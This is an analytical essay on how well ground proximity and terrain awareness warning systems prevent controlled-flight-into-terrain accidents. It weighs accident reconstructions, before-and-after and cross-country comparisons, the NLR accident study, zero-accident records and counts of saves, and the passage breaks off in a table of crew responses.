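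The National Air Transportation Association, which represents charter companies, noted that the airline and commuter study included no charter aircraft with fewer than ten seats. The FAA conceded this, and Volpe reviewed the charter accidents. It found that TAWS would have prevented six of them, and GPWS three of those six. Two of the six involved cargo aircraft, which the rule mostly exempts. The FAA kept them in the count because the same models could have been carrying passengers.

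### How good are the reconstructed flight paths?

A reconstruction of an accident's geometry is only as accurate as the records of it. Phillips (1999), in *Investigation of Controlled Flight into Terrain*, reconstructed 13 accidents from 1985 to 1997 for the Volpe Center. He and an FAA specialist chose them to supply test scenarios for manufacturers' TAWS designs. The cases are clear-cut rather than representative, so they can't show what percentage of accidents a warning would have prevented.

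Phillips used radar or flight recorder data directly when he had them. Otherwise he looked for mentions of altitude and navigation beacons in cockpit and radio conversations. He drew the most likely track on a map, listed the height of the terrain along it, and joined the known altitudes with straight lines.

Eight of the 13 aircraft, all of them commuter, corporate or private, had neither GPWS nor a flight data recorder. The evidence is therefore weakest for many of the crashes that matter most to the review, those of aircraft without GPWS.

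An Eastern Air Lines 727 hit Mount Illimani in Bolivia at 19,600 feet in 1985. A climbing expedition reached the wreck but had to turn back without the recorders. Phillips's table still gives altitudes to the nearest foot, such as 19,768 feet about three nautical miles before the impact. That precision is meaningless because the figure comes from a line drawn to represent the flight path.

For a 727 that crashed near Tegucigalpa, Honduras, in 1989, the altitudes over the last 2.8 nautical miles also lie on one straight line. About 0.6 miles before impact, this line passes 117 feet above the ground. The real aircraft could easily have been 100 feet higher or lower there, which could change when a calculated warning starts. There was probably still time for a useful warning, because the line is within 700 feet of the ground for the last 1.8 miles, or 43 seconds at an assumed 150 knots. The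 aircraft carried GPWS, but someone had disconnected it because Honduran law did not require it.

A difference of a few seconds can change the judgment of whether a warning would have prevented an accident. The FAA cites studies that put the average combined reaction time of pilot and aircraft at 12 to 15 seconds. Phillips says the aircraft at Cali hit the mountain 11 seconds after the first alert, but the cockpit recording continues for 13 seconds after that alert.

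### From a warning to a recovery

A warning prevents an accident only if it comes in time, the crew respond correctly and the aircraft then clears the terrain. This gives a simple formula for the effectiveness of a working device:

effectiveness = timely warning × correct response × successful recovery

The first factor is the share of accidents in which the device would warn in time. The second, correct response, is the share of those warnings that crews would act on properly. The third, successful recovery, is the share of those responses that would get the aircraft clear. The factors are related, since a longer warning makes both a correct response and a recovery more likely, but they can still be multiplied because each applies only to the cases left by the one before it.

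Suppose the device would warn in time in 95 percent of accidents, crews would respond correctly to 80 percent of those warnings, and 95 percent of those responses would succeed. The device would then prevent about 72 percent of the accidents (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95). Calling 95 percent of them preventable assumes that every crew would respond correctly and every recovery would work. The 80 percent is an illustration and may be too high. Richard Meikle, who leads NBAA's CFIT working group, calls pilots' response rates to terrain alerts "generally quite poor".

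Fitting every aircraft with a device of effectiveness *e* would cut the accident rate by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*). That is a 20-fold cut at 95 percent effectiveness but only a 3.6-fold cut at 72 percent. Using the higher figure to explain a large fall in CFIT therefore leaves almost none of the fall to credit to training, navigation or radar.

Mortimer and von Thaden (2000) tried to estimate all three factors at once in *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, which appeared thirteen days after the FAA published its rule. They found 15 CFIT crashes of commuter and charter aircraft in NTSB data for 1983 to 1998. They gave brief accounts of the crashes to 26 experienced pilots and asked how likely the crews would have been to avoid each crash with EGPWS. The median answer was 59 percent.

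If Volpe's 95 percent for timely warnings also held for these crashes, an overall figure of 59 percent would mean that crews respond correctly and recover after about 62 percent of timely warnings. The comparison is rough because the two sets of accidents differ.

The pilots' estimate also has weaknesses. They worked from short summaries rather than flight paths, so they had to guess when the alert would have come. They also had to guess how a stranger would react, which is hard. But they could answer with a probability, whereas Volpe classed each accident as preventable or not. CAST's experts also used graded scores when they compared safety measures. Until someone measures how crews actually respond, 59 percent is a more believable estimate of overall effectiveness than 95 percent, though neither is precise.

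### Hindsight

Unlike a reviewer, the crew did not know for certain that there was a mountain ahead or that the warning was real. They may have heard many **nuisance warnings**, which occur when the system works as designed but the aircraft is in a known, safe situation. The Civil Aviation Authority warned that at airfields where these are common, a crew could dismiss a genuine warning as another nuisance warning.

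One of the crashes that NBAA and the FAA argued about shows how hard this can be to judge. In December 1991 a Beechjet took off from Rome, Georgia, and stayed low under the clouds while its crew waited for permission to climb through them. According to Phillips, the captain said on the cockpit recording, "We're going to have to get away from that mountain down there pretty soon." The pilots then discussed which way to turn, and the first officer asked whether he should just climb into the cloud. Shortly afterwards the plane hit the mountain about 120 feet below its summit, and all nine people aboard died.

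The FAA could argue that a "pull up" command would have answered the first officer's question. But the crew already knew about the mountain, so they might instead have dismissed an alert as something they already knew and kept looking for a way around. We can't determine from the flight path how they would have responded.

A Learjet crash near Eagle, Colorado, in 1987 raises the same doubt. On a dark, clear night, the pilot could probably see the airport until the last one to three seconds, when an unlit ridge blocked his view. The aircraft hit the ridge 22 feet below the top, so almost any climb would have saved it. It is much less certain that a pilot who could see the runway lights would have believed a terrain warning.

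### Choosing the accidents

Apart from the definition of CFIT, three choices affect the result.

The estimate depends partly on whether the aircraft in the sample already had the device. Suppose 100 flights would hit terrain without GPWS, and GPWS saves 72 of them. A reviewer who looks only at crashes of equipped aircraft sees the other 28 and finds that the device failed every time. Reviewers need crashes of aircraft without GPWS to estimate what it prevents, and crashes of aircraft with GPWS but not TAWS to estimate what TAWS adds. Piedmont Airlines pointed out that many turboprops had only recently received GPWS and that nobody had yet tested its effect on them. The FAA agreed that the accident record did not conclusively show GPWS to be inadequate, but required TAWS anyway because GPWS was still failing to prevent some accidents.

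Honeywell's predecessor AlliedSignal studied data from real CFIT crashes before setting the EGPWS alerts at about 60 and 30 seconds before impact, looking for the best compromise between early alerts and nuisance alarms. If some of those crashes were also in Volpe's sample, the studies partly tested the system on cases it was designed to handle, and it would probably do less well on new ones.

A sample of past accidents can show what a device would have prevented, but not what accidents it might cause, for instance by distracting a crew or making them too confident near terrain. The Regional Airline Association asked the FAA to find out whether TAWS would lead to more approach-and-landing accidents. Answering that requires data from aircraft that fly with the system.

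## Comparing aircraft with and without terrain warning

We can estimate what a warning system achieved in service by comparing flights that had it with flights that did not. In the earlier formula, this means estimating *r*\*, the CFIT rate that equipped flights would have had without the device, from real flights without it. Those can be earlier flights, flights in other countries, or flights by unequipped aircraft in the same years. We don't have to guess how crews would have responded to a warning, because the record of equipped aircraft includes the crews who responded badly. However, each of these comparisons introduces confounders.

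### Before and after a mandate

If terrain warnings work, the CFIT rate should fall gradually after a mandate as airlines install the equipment, and mainly in the types of aircraft that the rule covers. Accidents that terrain warnings cannot prevent, such as runway overruns, should not fall as much.

Most claims that terrain warning worked rest only on a fall in controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents. IATA's *CFIT* (2016), for example, gives 1974 as the year ground proximity warning systems became mandatory for large aircraft and calls it evident that CFIT accidents have fallen significantly since. Any other improvement after 1974 would produce the same pattern, and so would a return to the average after the bad years that prompted the rule.

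GPWS also has no clear starting date, because airlines were installing it voluntarily in the early 1970s and by 1974 Boeing fitted it to every new aircraft. If the device prevents a share *e* of CFIT accidents, and equipped and unequipped flights are otherwise equally risky, then raising the share of flights equipped from *a* to *b* reduces the CFIT rate by a factor of (1 − *ae*)/(1 − *be*). With an effectiveness of 70 percent, a mandate that raises the equipped share from zero to 95 percent cuts the rate threefold. If 30 percent of flights already had the device, the same mandate cuts the rate only 2.4-fold.

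The formula also limits how large a fall can be credited to the device. At 95 percent equipage, even a perfect device can cut the rate only twentyfold, because the other 5 percent of flights are as dangerous as before. Estimates by Honeywell's own engineers imply a similar limit. They put the risk of CFIT at about one in a million flights without a warning system, one in 3 million with GPWS and one in 30 million with EGPWS (AIN, 2008), so going from no warning system to EGPWS on every flight would cut the rate thirtyfold. If Bateman's hundredfold fall were accurate, other causes would have to explain at least a further threefold fall. But his data fit any fall of more than about eighteenfold, so there may be nothing left for other causes to explain.

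Twelve years later, Bateman made a different before-and-after argument in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* (Bateman, 2015). He pointed out that the rate of hull losses (accidents that destroy the aircraft or leave it not worth repairing) among Western-built jets had fallen about 2.5-fold in 20 years. That is a 60 percent reduction, so a device that prevents only CFIT could account for all of it only if CFIT had caused at least 60 percent of hull losses. Its share was probably never that high. In 1976–1982, CFIT accounted for 48 of the 126 fatal passenger accidents that the Civil Aviation Authority classified, or 38 percent. If its share of hull losses was no higher, even a device that prevented every CFIT accident would account for less than two-thirds of the fall.

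The study *Did Technology Improve Safety?* traces CFIT accidents through the history of GPWS and EGPWS. According to its abstract, CFIT accidents increased substantially because aviation was growing fast, but the situation improved once GPWS became mandatory in commercial aircraft. The study also found that most CFIT accidents involved general aviation aircraft (broadly, private and other non-airline flying) without a warning system, and that CFIT had declined considerably in developed countries but not in developing ones. It concludes that all civil aircraft should have to carry the equipment.

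These findings are consistent with terrain warning being effective, but they do not measure how effective it is. If the number of accidents increased because aviation grew, each flight could still have become safer. The finding about general aviation may reflect other differences between aircraft. Small private aircraft often have one pilot and simpler instruments, so they could have more CFIT accidents than airliners even if both carried GPWS.

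### Countries with and without a mandate

If the device works, countries that require it should have lower CFIT rates, and the gap should widen as they equip more of their aircraft than other countries do. The broad pattern is consistent with this. In the early 2000s, TAWS was compulsory for airlines in North America and Europe, while Flight International reported that few operators in many parts of Asia, South America and Africa were adding it to older aircraft. According to Bateman's figures as printed, the CFIT risk for large jets was about six times as high outside North America and western Europe.

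But Flight International reported that Bateman himself credited only part of the improvement to the mandates and the wider installation of terrain warning. Airlines in the richer regions also had newer aircraft, more reliable engines and better training in crew teamwork. Many routinely analyzed flight data to find risky flying before it led to an accident. Analysts told Flight International that airlines with many years of such monitoring had measurably better safety rates than those without it. A country that enforces a rule on terrain warning probably enforces its other safety rules too, so a comparison between countries would show a large gap even if the device did nothing.

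From 1988 to 1994, ICAO required GPWS on large aircraft flying internationally but not on domestic flights. Khatwa and Roelen (1997), in *Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents of air taxi, regional and major operators*, found that major airlines' scheduled international flights had 0.43 fatal CFIT accidents per million in those years, 3.8 times the domestic rate of 0.11. If the requirement were the main difference between the two groups, the international rate should have been lower.

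GPWS does not cause crashes, but domestic and international flights differed in other ways. Much of the world's domestic flying took place in the United States, which had good radar coverage and required GPWS on domestic flights too. International crews also fly more often to unfamiliar airports. These differences were large enough to hide whatever benefit GPWS gave international flights. In another comparison, differences of the same size could make a useless device look very effective.

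A fairer test would compare airlines from different countries that fly to the same airports. They would share the terrain, radar and approach procedures, so they would differ mainly in their crews and aircraft.

### The NLR study of 156 accidents

The most direct comparison is between aircraft with and without terrain warning in the same years. The National Aerospace Laboratory of the Netherlands (NLR) set out to make this comparison and similar ones for dozens of other factors. Flight Safety Digest published the full results as *An Analysis of Controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) Accidents of Commercial Operators 1988 through 1994* (1996). NLR researchers Ratan Khatwa and Alfred Roelen gathered 156 fatal CFIT accidents from accident databases around the world. They included jets, turboprops and piston aircraft of any size flying for commercial operators, and left out corporate, private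 and training flights.

In their 1997 paper, Khatwa and Roelen could establish whether the aircraft had GPWS in 108 of the 156 accidents. Of those aircraft, 27 had it and 81, or 75 percent, did not. They called this a "disturbing finding", but it does not by itself prove that GPWS works.

We can't judge the effectiveness of GPWS from the figure without knowing how many flights had it. If 75 percent of all comparable flights also lacked it, then equipped and unequipped aircraft had the same accident rate per flight. To get the ratio of the two rates, we divide the ratio of equipped to unequipped accidents (27 to 81) by the ratio of equipped to unequipped flights.

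| Share of comparable flights with GPWS | CFIT rate with GPWS compared with the rate without |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 times as high |
| 25 percent | The same |
| 50 percent | One-third |
| 75 percent | One-ninth |
| 90 percent | One twenty-seventh |

Khatwa and Roelen originally aimed, among other things, to calculate the risk associated with each factor. They explained that this requires the same information about flights that did not crash. They could not get most of that information in the time they had, so they did not estimate how effective GPWS was.

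The average of 75 percent also hides large differences between operators. Major airlines had 36 of the accidents, and at least 22 of those aircraft (61 percent) carried GPWS. In the 47 air taxi accidents, no aircraft was known to have it. The major airlines' figure doesn't show that GPWS was useless, because it doesn't account for how many of their flights had the device. If 90 percent of those flights had GPWS, and the other 14 aircraft that crashed did not, the accident rate with GPWS was 83 percent lower than the rate without it.

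The overall percentage therefore depends on how many air taxis are in the sample, which depended partly on whose records were easiest to get. North America accounted for more than a third of the accidents because the United States publishes good data on small operators. In 48 accidents the equipment was unknown, so the share of aircraft without GPWS could be anywhere from 52 to 83 percent, depending on how many of those 48 had it.

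Researchers who lack data on ordinary flights could instead check what share of the aircraft in unrelated accidents, such as runway overruns, carried GPWS. Suppose 60 percent did, compared with 25 percent of the aircraft in CFIT accidents. The odds that a crashed aircraft had GPWS would be 3 to 2 in the other accidents and 1 to 3 in CFIT accidents, which suggests that GPWS cut the CFIT rate by 78 percent. This method corrects for some confounding, because a careless operator should have more accidents of every kind. It fails if the operators without GPWS had a problem specific to terrain, such as flying mostly to mountain airports without radar.

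Even this comparison requires accident reports that record which equipment the aircraft carried. IATA later studied how terrain warning systems had performed and found 67 CFIT accidents between 2005 and 2014, but only nine had reports in English with enough detail to analyze.

### A perfect record

Several writers reported that no aircraft equipped with EGPWS had ever had a CFIT accident. AIN reported none in more than 60 million flights over the system's first seven years, or until about 2003. Potter (2006) made the claim for US airline, charter and private flying. Oster and colleagues (2013) wrote that ground proximity warning devices had "all but eliminated" CFIT for aircraft that carry them.

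Aircraft that have had no accidents may still be at risk of one. If the true rate is *r* accidents per flight, the chance of no accidents in *N* flights is close to *e*^(−*rN*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This chance falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. Zero accidents in *N* flights therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above 3/*N*.

For 60 million flights, the limit is one accident in 20 million flights. AIN concluded that EGPWS was "performing better than advertised" because there had been no accidents, while Honeywell's estimate of one in 30 million flights implied two. But with an average of two, there is still a 14 percent chance of seeing none. The record was consistent with Honeywell's estimate, and also with a risk 50 percent higher.

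To decide whether EGPWS made a difference, we also need to know how many accidents the same 60 million flights would have had without it. That number depends heavily on where the aircraft flew.

| CFIT rate assumed without EGPWS | Accidents expected in 60 million flights | Chance of none if EGPWS made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell's estimate for aircraft with GPWS: 1 in 3 million flights | 20 | About 2 in a billion |
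| NLR's worldwide average for major airlines, 1988–1994: 0.24 per million | 14 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Boeing's estimate for North America in the early 1990s: 0.03 per million | 1.8 | 17 percent |

At worldwide accident rates, the record of no accidents is overwhelming evidence for EGPWS. At North American rates, aircraft with the older equipment would have had about one chance in six of the same record. The flights surely had a mixture of these rates. If four-fifths had the North American rate and the rest had the worldwide average, we would expect about four accidents with the older equipment, and the chance of none would be a little over 1 percent. The record is therefore good evidence that EGPWS helped, but weaker than it might seem from 60 million flights without an accident.

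US airlines provide the weakest test because they already had so few CFIT accidents. A rate of 0.03 per million flights amounts to an expected three accidents in 100 million flights, which is about five years of US airline traffic by AIN's figures. Potter's claim is more impressive for charter and commuter aircraft, which had many more CFIT accidents to prevent. In NLR's sample, US regional operators averaged 2.7 fatal CFIT accidents a year, while major US airlines had none.

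### Ten crashes

A device's perfect record is stronger evidence that it works when similar aircraft without it are still crashing. The strongest evidence of this kind for TAWS is in the Flight Safety Foundation's annual review. *Steady State* (Burin, 2009) reported ten CFIT accidents to commercial jets over the previous four years. Fewer than 10 percent of the world's commercial jets lacked TAWS in that period, and no aircraft with a "functional" TAWS had ever had a CFIT accident.

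This calculation assumes for now that none of the ten aircraft had TAWS and that aircraft without it made 10 percent of flights. If TAWS did nothing and the two groups were otherwise alike, each accident would have had a one in ten chance of involving an aircraft without TAWS. The chance that all ten accidents would involve such aircraft is one in 10 billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

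A confounder might explain why all ten accidents happened to jets without TAWS. Those jets were probably older, and many belonged to airlines with less money for training and maintenance. Let *q* be the share of flights without TAWS, and suppose those flights were *k* times as dangerous for reasons unrelated to the device. If TAWS does nothing, the chance that any one accident happens to an unequipped jet is *kq*/(*kq* + 1 − *q*), and the chance that all ten do is this number to the tenth power.

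Reversing the same calculation gives the lowest effectiveness compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with all ten accidents happening to unequipped jets.

| Danger of unequipped flights for other reasons (*k*) | Chance of 10 out of 10 if TAWS does nothing | Lowest effectiveness compatible with 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 1 in 10 billion | 96 percent |
| 3 times | 1 in a million | 88 percent |
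| 5 times | 0.00003 | 81 percent |
| 10 times | 0.002 | 61 percent |
| 20 times | 0.02 | 22 percent |
| 30 times | 0.07 | Zero |

If TAWS had no effect, the unequipped flights must have been roughly 30 times as dangerous for other reasons. If they were 10 times as dangerous for other reasons, TAWS must still have prevented well over half of the terrain accidents that equipped flights would otherwise have had.

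A value of 10 for *k* is believable. Flight Safety Digest cites an earlier study of approach and landing accidents, which found that approaches without terminal radar had three times the risk, and those without precise vertical guidance had about five times the risk. An airline flying mostly to badly equipped airports could therefore be several times as dangerous as average before we consider its crews or aircraft.

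As a rough check, Burin's list shows 19 major accidents to commercial jets in 2008, two of them CFIT. Eight of the 19 jets belonged to North American or western European airlines, including British Airways, Ryanair and Continental, and had to carry TAWS. If their systems were working, then by Burin's account none of the eight had a CFIT accident, so at least eight of the other 17 accidents happened to equipped jets.

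At most 9 of the 17 accidents could then have involved jets without TAWS. If those jets made 10 percent of flights, their rate of other accidents was at most about 10 times that of equipped jets. The actual ratio was probably lower, since some of the nine jets likely had TAWS. With only 17 accidents, chance variation could raise the upper limit to about 30, and the difference between the two groups might be larger for CFIT than for accidents in general. Still, *k* = 10 looks closer to the upper end of the plausible range than to the middle.

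Assuming that unequipped jets made 10 percent of flights probably makes TAWS look less effective than it was. Burin's 10 percent is a share of aircraft, and old aircraft tend to fly less. About 7 percent of the world's jets were not in service. If unequipped jets made only 5 percent of flights and TAWS had no effect, they would have to be more than 50 times as dangerous as equipped jets for other reasons for this result to have even a 5 percent chance of occurring.

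### What "functional" leaves out

The word "functional" in Burin's claim excludes crashes of TAWS-equipped aircraft in which the unit had failed or the crew had switched it off. This is reasonable if we want to know what the device can do when it works. But an airline or regulator usually wants to know what happens after aircraft are fitted with it, including when the system is broken or disconnected.

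The exclusion also weakens the calculation above. Burin's claim would still be true if one of the ten crashed jets had a TAWS that was not working. The split would then be nine jets without TAWS and one with it. With *k* = 10, the chance of a result at least that lopsided if TAWS does nothing is 0.016, ten times the earlier figure.

Alternatively, we can count jets with broken systems as unequipped, provided we do so for ordinary flights as well as for crashes. If TAWS was not working on 5 percent of the flights by equipped jets, the share of all flights without working TAWS rises from 10 to 14.5 percent, and the chance of 10 out of 10 rises from 0.002 to 0.01. Either correction weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it.

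A TAWS can also be switched on, and would be recorded as functional on most lists, but still give less protection than it should. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) recommended current software, a current database and a satellite position source, with a function that calculates height from satellite signals. These features give earlier warnings near the runway and protect against a wrongly set altimeter.

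The database matters as much as the software. During early EGPWS test flights in the Cascade Mountains, the pilots found a mountain that was 1,000 feet higher than the database showed, an error that came from the original map. Bateman told AIN that the data were "not even close" to perfect. If an aircraft had hit that mountain, investigators could have described its TAWS as working normally or as defective, and the perfect record would have stood only if they called it defective.

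To avoid this, researchers should decide what counts as functional before looking at the accidents. They should also report the result for all aircraft with TAWS installed, whatever the system's condition. The choice of definition matters for two of the four later crashes that Bateman describes. In one, the crew had switched the system off, and in the other, old software gave the warning slightly late. Both definitions include crashes in which the crew ignored a working system, and crashes of that kind ended the perfect record in 2010.

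### Using the staggered mandates

A **difference-in-differences** study combines comparisons over time and between aircraft, which removes some of the confounding in each. It measures the change in a group that gets the device and subtracts the change over the same years in a group that does not. For accident rates, dividing one change by the other is usually better than subtracting.

Suppose commuter aircraft that must install GPWS have 20 CFIT accidents in the ten years before the rule and 5 in the ten years after. Similar aircraft exempt from the rule have 15 and then 10. If the number of flights stays the same, the first group's accident rate falls to 25 percent of its old level and the second group's to 66.7 percent. The second group's decline is an estimate of what better training, charts and radar would have achieved without GPWS. Dividing 25 by 66.7 gives 0.375, so the estimated effect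 of GPWS is a cut of about 62 percent in the accident rate.

The mandates created several pairs of groups that could support a study like this, in addition to the 1992 rule for turboprops.

| Rule | Aircraft that had to carry the device | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's first GPWS standard | Large aircraft on international flights, if individually certified from 1 July 1979 | Similar aircraft certified earlier, for which GPWS was only recommended |
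| ICAO standard of 31 December 1998 | Aircraft above 5,700 kg or with more than nine passengers, on international flights | The same types on domestic flights, in countries without their own rule |
| FAA's TAWS rule of 2000 | Turbine airplanes built after 29 March 2002 | Older airplanes, which had until 29 March 2005 |
| FAA's TAWS rule of 2000 | All turbine airplanes with six or more passenger seats | Piston airplanes and helicopters, which the rule did not cover |

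Some of these comparisons are better than others. An aircraft certified in June 1979 is almost identical to one certified in July, but few aircraft were certified close to the cutoff, and many of the older ones may already have had GPWS. Helicopters and airplanes differ clearly in equipment, but helicopters fly so differently that their accident rate is a poor guide to what would have happened to airplanes without terrain warning.

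The method assumes that without the mandate, both groups would have improved in the same proportion. Researchers can test this in part by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule. They can also repeat the calculation for accidents that GPWS cannot affect. If the mandate seems to have reduced engine failures as well, something else was improving in the group subject to the mandate. Researchers also need to know which aircraft actually had GPWS and when, because early installation would make it look less effective than it is.

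The small number of accidents may be the greatest obstacle. Even with 50 accidents in total, the example's 95 percent interval for the effect runs from an 89 percent cut to a 33 percent increase. At the rate NLR found, US regional operators would have about 27 fatal CFIT accidents in ten years, so the example's numbers are not unusually small. A convincing study would probably need to combine data from several countries or several rules.

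None of the studies above uses this design. Bateman's regional figures come closest. They show that CFIT risk has fallen greatly since 1975 in North America and western Europe but has not changed in many parts of Asia, South America and Africa. However, training, radar and aircraft also changed differently across those regions, so the design's main assumption does not hold.

The FAA's Capstone program in Alaska is a more promising setting, because it equipped only part of a regional fleet. Aircraft with and without the equipment flew over the same terrain and in the same weather, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between countries. But the equipped aircraft received satellite navigation and traffic and weather information along with a terrain display, so a comparison would measure the effect of the whole package. The comparison could also be biased if the most safety-conscious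 operators joined first, because their accident rate might already have been falling faster.

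## Checking the record of warnings heeded, ignored and never given

Accident rates can show that fewer aircraft hit the ground, but we have to infer why. Reports and recordings of individual warnings are more direct, because they show that a warning sounded in a particular cockpit and whether the crew then climbed. Better charts and training can also lower an accident rate, but they can't produce a spoken "pull up" warning to a crew who thought they were safe.

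A **save** is a flight on which, as far as anyone can tell, a warning prevented an accident. That is still a counterfactual judgment, but it concerns one flight whose position, weather and crew we may know in detail. Nobody knows how many warnings went unreported, so a list of saves does not give a rate.

### Reports from the early years of GPWS

The crash of TWA 514 also led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and controllers can report hazards to NASA in confidence. In *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, Porter and Loomis (1981) searched ASRS reports from July 1976 to October 1980, soon after the FAA's first GPWS rule. They looked at both GPWS and MSAW, the low-altitude alert for controllers.

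| Reports or events | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports in the database | About 23,000 |
| Relevant to flight toward terrain | 258 |
| Specific events, not general hazards | 188 |
| Specific events, without false or inappropriate alarms | 159 |
| GPWS or MSAW worked properly | 24 |
| GPWS or MSAW gave the first warning | 18 (10 GPWS, 8 MSAW) |
| GPWS or MSAW probably prevented a disaster | 6 (3 GPWS, 3 MSAW) |

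Porter and Loomis themselves judged the six events to be probable saves. They considered the number conservative because some of the other events were hard to assess. The cockpit device accounts for only three of the six.

In the other 141 of the 159 events, the first warning came from another source or there was no warning. Often a controller or pilot noticed the error. In one case a four-engine transport descended too low in cloud, and MSAW gave no alert, reportedly because maintenance staff had turned it off without telling anyone. The controller happened to see the altitude on his screen and had the tower warn the crew. Witnesses said the aircraft missed a building by about 100 feet.

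Porter and Loomis also counted terrain accidents involving US airlines anywhere or foreign airlines in the United States. There were 17 in 1971–1975 and 2 in 1976–1980, and in one of those two the crew ignored a GPWS alarm. They put the probability of such a fall by chance at less than seven in a million. That is the figure you get if you take 17 as the expected number for any five years, but the early 1970s were unusually bad. Allowing for chance in both periods and assuming equal traffic, the probability is about 1 in 2,700. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but this is another before-and-after comparison, and other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the fall.

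*The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) concluded that the two systems had dramatically reduced accidents, and gave part of the credit to the persistence of their alarms, especially that of GPWS. In *Terrain, Terrain Pull-up!* (2014), Connell, Brauch and Wichner presented airline incidents from the same reporting system at an industry safety meeting.

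### Tucson, 2002

One of the airline reports in NASA's system comes from the crew of a Boeing 737-400 approaching Tucson, Arizona, on a clear night in 2002. The crew said they were somewhat tired and complacent after a long day. They accepted a visual approach, in which pilots keep clear of terrain by eye, while still too far from the airport. They then began to descend too soon.

A 4,682-foot peak lies about 15 miles out, just south of the approach path. EGPWS sounded "terrain, terrain". In the report, which AOPA quotes, the crew member wrote that "technology saved the day!"

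This is good evidence that the crew had not noticed the danger, because they were admitting their own mistakes. Unlimited visibility was little help, since a dark mountain can be invisible on a clear night. But AOPA's excerpt does not include the aircraft's altitude or its distance from the peak, so we can't tell whether it would have hit the mountain. "Terrain, terrain" also normally comes before "pull up", so the crew might have had another warning. The warning probably prevented a crash at Tucson, but this could have been a close call that would have ended safely anyway.

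An incident near Asahikawa, Japan, in October 2010 is more convincing because investigators published the aircraft's path relative to the terrain. A controller giving headings to a Boeing 737-800 in cloud had failed to keep it above the minimum altitude for the area. The crew couldn't see the mountains and had lost track of their position relative to them. According to Bateman, they acted on two "pull up" warnings and passed within 655 feet of a summit.

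### Why counts of saves can be too high

A climb after a warning does not always mean the warning prevented an accident. The crew may have already found the mistake, as happened on a night departure from Salt Lake City that Porter and Loomis describe. The copilot had written down a cleared altitude of 7,000 feet instead of 31,000. The captain became concerned and asked the controller, and the crew had just started to climb when GPWS sounded. An island in the Great Salt Lake with a peak near 6,650 feet had triggered the warning.

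In other cases the aircraft would have missed the ground anyway. An airliner flying in cloud at 13,000 feet got a "pull up" warning, and the crew climbed immediately. The warning and the response were both correct, but the terrain below rose only to 11,918 feet, so the aircraft would have cleared it by 1,082 feet without them.

Somebody else may also have prompted the climb. In 2003 a regional jet approaching State College, Pennsylvania, leveled off more than 1,000 feet too low because the first officer had set the wrong altimeter pressure. EGPWS sounded, but he mistook it for a low-speed alert. The crew did nothing until the controller told them to climb. They came within an estimated 85 feet of an antenna. Someone who knew only that EGPWS sounded and the crew climbed could easily credit the warning instead of the controller.

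These problems apply to the manufacturer's lists. By early 2007, Honeywell had credited EGPWS with preventing a possible CFIT accident in more than 50 incidents, some with helicopters and corporate aircraft. It later found a much larger set of events in the memory of the warning units. 50SkyShades' *Hazardous Airliner Landings Are Rare, Data Show, but Pilot Reporting Lags*, a reprint of a 2015 Wall Street Journal article, reports 224 premature descents with "pull up" warnings in nearly 24.4 million flights, or about one in 109,000.

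Most of the 224 events were probably not saves. At the accident rates Honeywell's engineers estimated, the 24.4 million flights would have produced about 24 accidents with no warning system, or about 8 with GPWS. Even if all of those accidents would have been premature descents, at most about one in nine of the 224 events was a save compared with having no warning system, and about one in 28 compared with having GPWS.

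None of the 224 descents ended in a crash, but the data would include few or no crashes however badly crews responded to warnings. Honeywell collects the data when airlines send in units for service, upgrade or repair, and a unit destroyed in a crash doesn't come back.

A better way to count saves is to estimate the probability that each flight would have crashed without the warning, and add up the probabilities. Suppose reviewers examine ten incidents and decide that, without the warning, three had an 80 percent chance of ending in a crash and seven had a 10 percent chance. The expected number of accidents prevented is 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.1, or 3.1, while counting every incident as a save would give 10.

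### Why they can also be too low

Many cases in which a warning prevented an accident are never listed. Pilots and controllers had not reported most of Honeywell's 224 events. Bateman wrote that many pilots still hesitate to report an incident unless a controller, a passenger or their airline reports it first. Honeywell's engineers also help airlines investigate incidents privately, and keep the results confidential.

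The terrain display, which Volpe expected to provide most of the benefit for airlines, can prevent accidents without producing any record, because a crew who turn away early never get an alert. But in IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), Honeywell reports that neither pilot had selected the display before 65 percent of terrain alerts. The share of all flights without it on is probably lower, because crews who use it should get fewer alerts.

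Terrain warnings may also help prevent accidents other than CFIT. In December 2014, the crew of a Saab 2000 near Sumburgh, in the UK, lost control after a lightning strike because they didn't realize that the autopilot was still engaged. They recovered from a rapid descent toward the sea after EGPWS warnings. A crash would have counted as loss of control, so the CFIT rate would not reflect any part the warnings played in avoiding it.

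### How crews respond to warnings

Each EGPWS unit also stores data from 20 seconds before an alert to 10 seconds after it, which shows how quickly pilots react. Darby (2012) reports in *À la Mode* that Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell studied these recordings from more than 18 million flights. He counted a response when the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees, and found that the most common response time was two seconds. There was little difference in how quickly or how often pilots responded to "terrain, pull up" and to milder alerts, although he had expected faster and more frequent responses to "terrain, pull up".

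The two-second figure covers only the time until the nose starts to rise, so it is consistent with the 12 to 15 seconds that the FAA cited for pilot and aircraft together. The figure also excludes pilots who never responded. A rise of 1.4 degrees is far less than the maneuver that IATA's guidance describes for a warning at night or in cloud, in which pilots apply maximum thrust, disconnect the autopilot, raise the nose almost to the stall warning and keep climbing until the danger has passed. Some of the recorded responses may have been normal landings, because two-thirds of the "sink rate" alerts occurred below 200 feet, where a pilot may soon raise the nose to touch down.

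The units don't record the date, time or weather. Ishihara noted that many alerts might have occurred in clear daylight, when standard procedures did not require pilots to respond. A low response rate in these data could therefore mean that crews ignored danger or saw that there was none.

In its 2018 report, IATA examined 51 accidents and incidents from 2008 to 2017 whose written accounts mentioned GPWS or TAWS.

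| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crew did not respond adequately | 24 | 47% |
| Crew responded properly | 20 | 39% |
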